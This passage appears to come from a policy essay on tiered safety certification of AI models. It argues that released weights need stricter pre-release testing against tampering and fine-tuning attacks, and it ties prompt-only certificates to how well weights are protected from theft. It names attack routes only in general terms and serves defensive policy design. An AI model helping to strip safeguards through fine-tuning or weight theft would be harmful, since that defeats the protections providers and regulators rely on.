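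| The model can now search the web or read users' documents | Prompts that supply or lead to dangerous documents |
| The provider starts a fine-tuning service | The service tier |
| The provider publishes the weights | The weights tier, before release |

A certificate's expiry date is useful only if someone can act on it. GlobalPlatform contrasts smartcards, which are often hard to update, with connected devices, which often get regular security patches. A closed model is like a connected device because the provider can repair it or switch it off. Released weights are like a smartcard, since a certifier can withdraw the certificate when a new attack appears, but the copies stay on people's computers. The tests before release therefore have to allow for attacks that nobody has invented yet, which justifies a larger budget and a stricter pass mark than for a closed model.

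Che and colleagues note that Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3 but did not mention tampering attacks in its published accounts of their safety tests.

A prompt-only certificate depends on how well the provider protects the weights, because theft can move a model from the prompt tier to the weights tier. The EU code's safety chapter requires companies to defend their unreleased weights against, among others, groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A prompt-only certificate could name the same group as the strongest thief it assumes the provider can stop. If the weights leaked anyway, the certificate would no longer apply, and only a pass in the weights tier would indicate what the thieves could recover.
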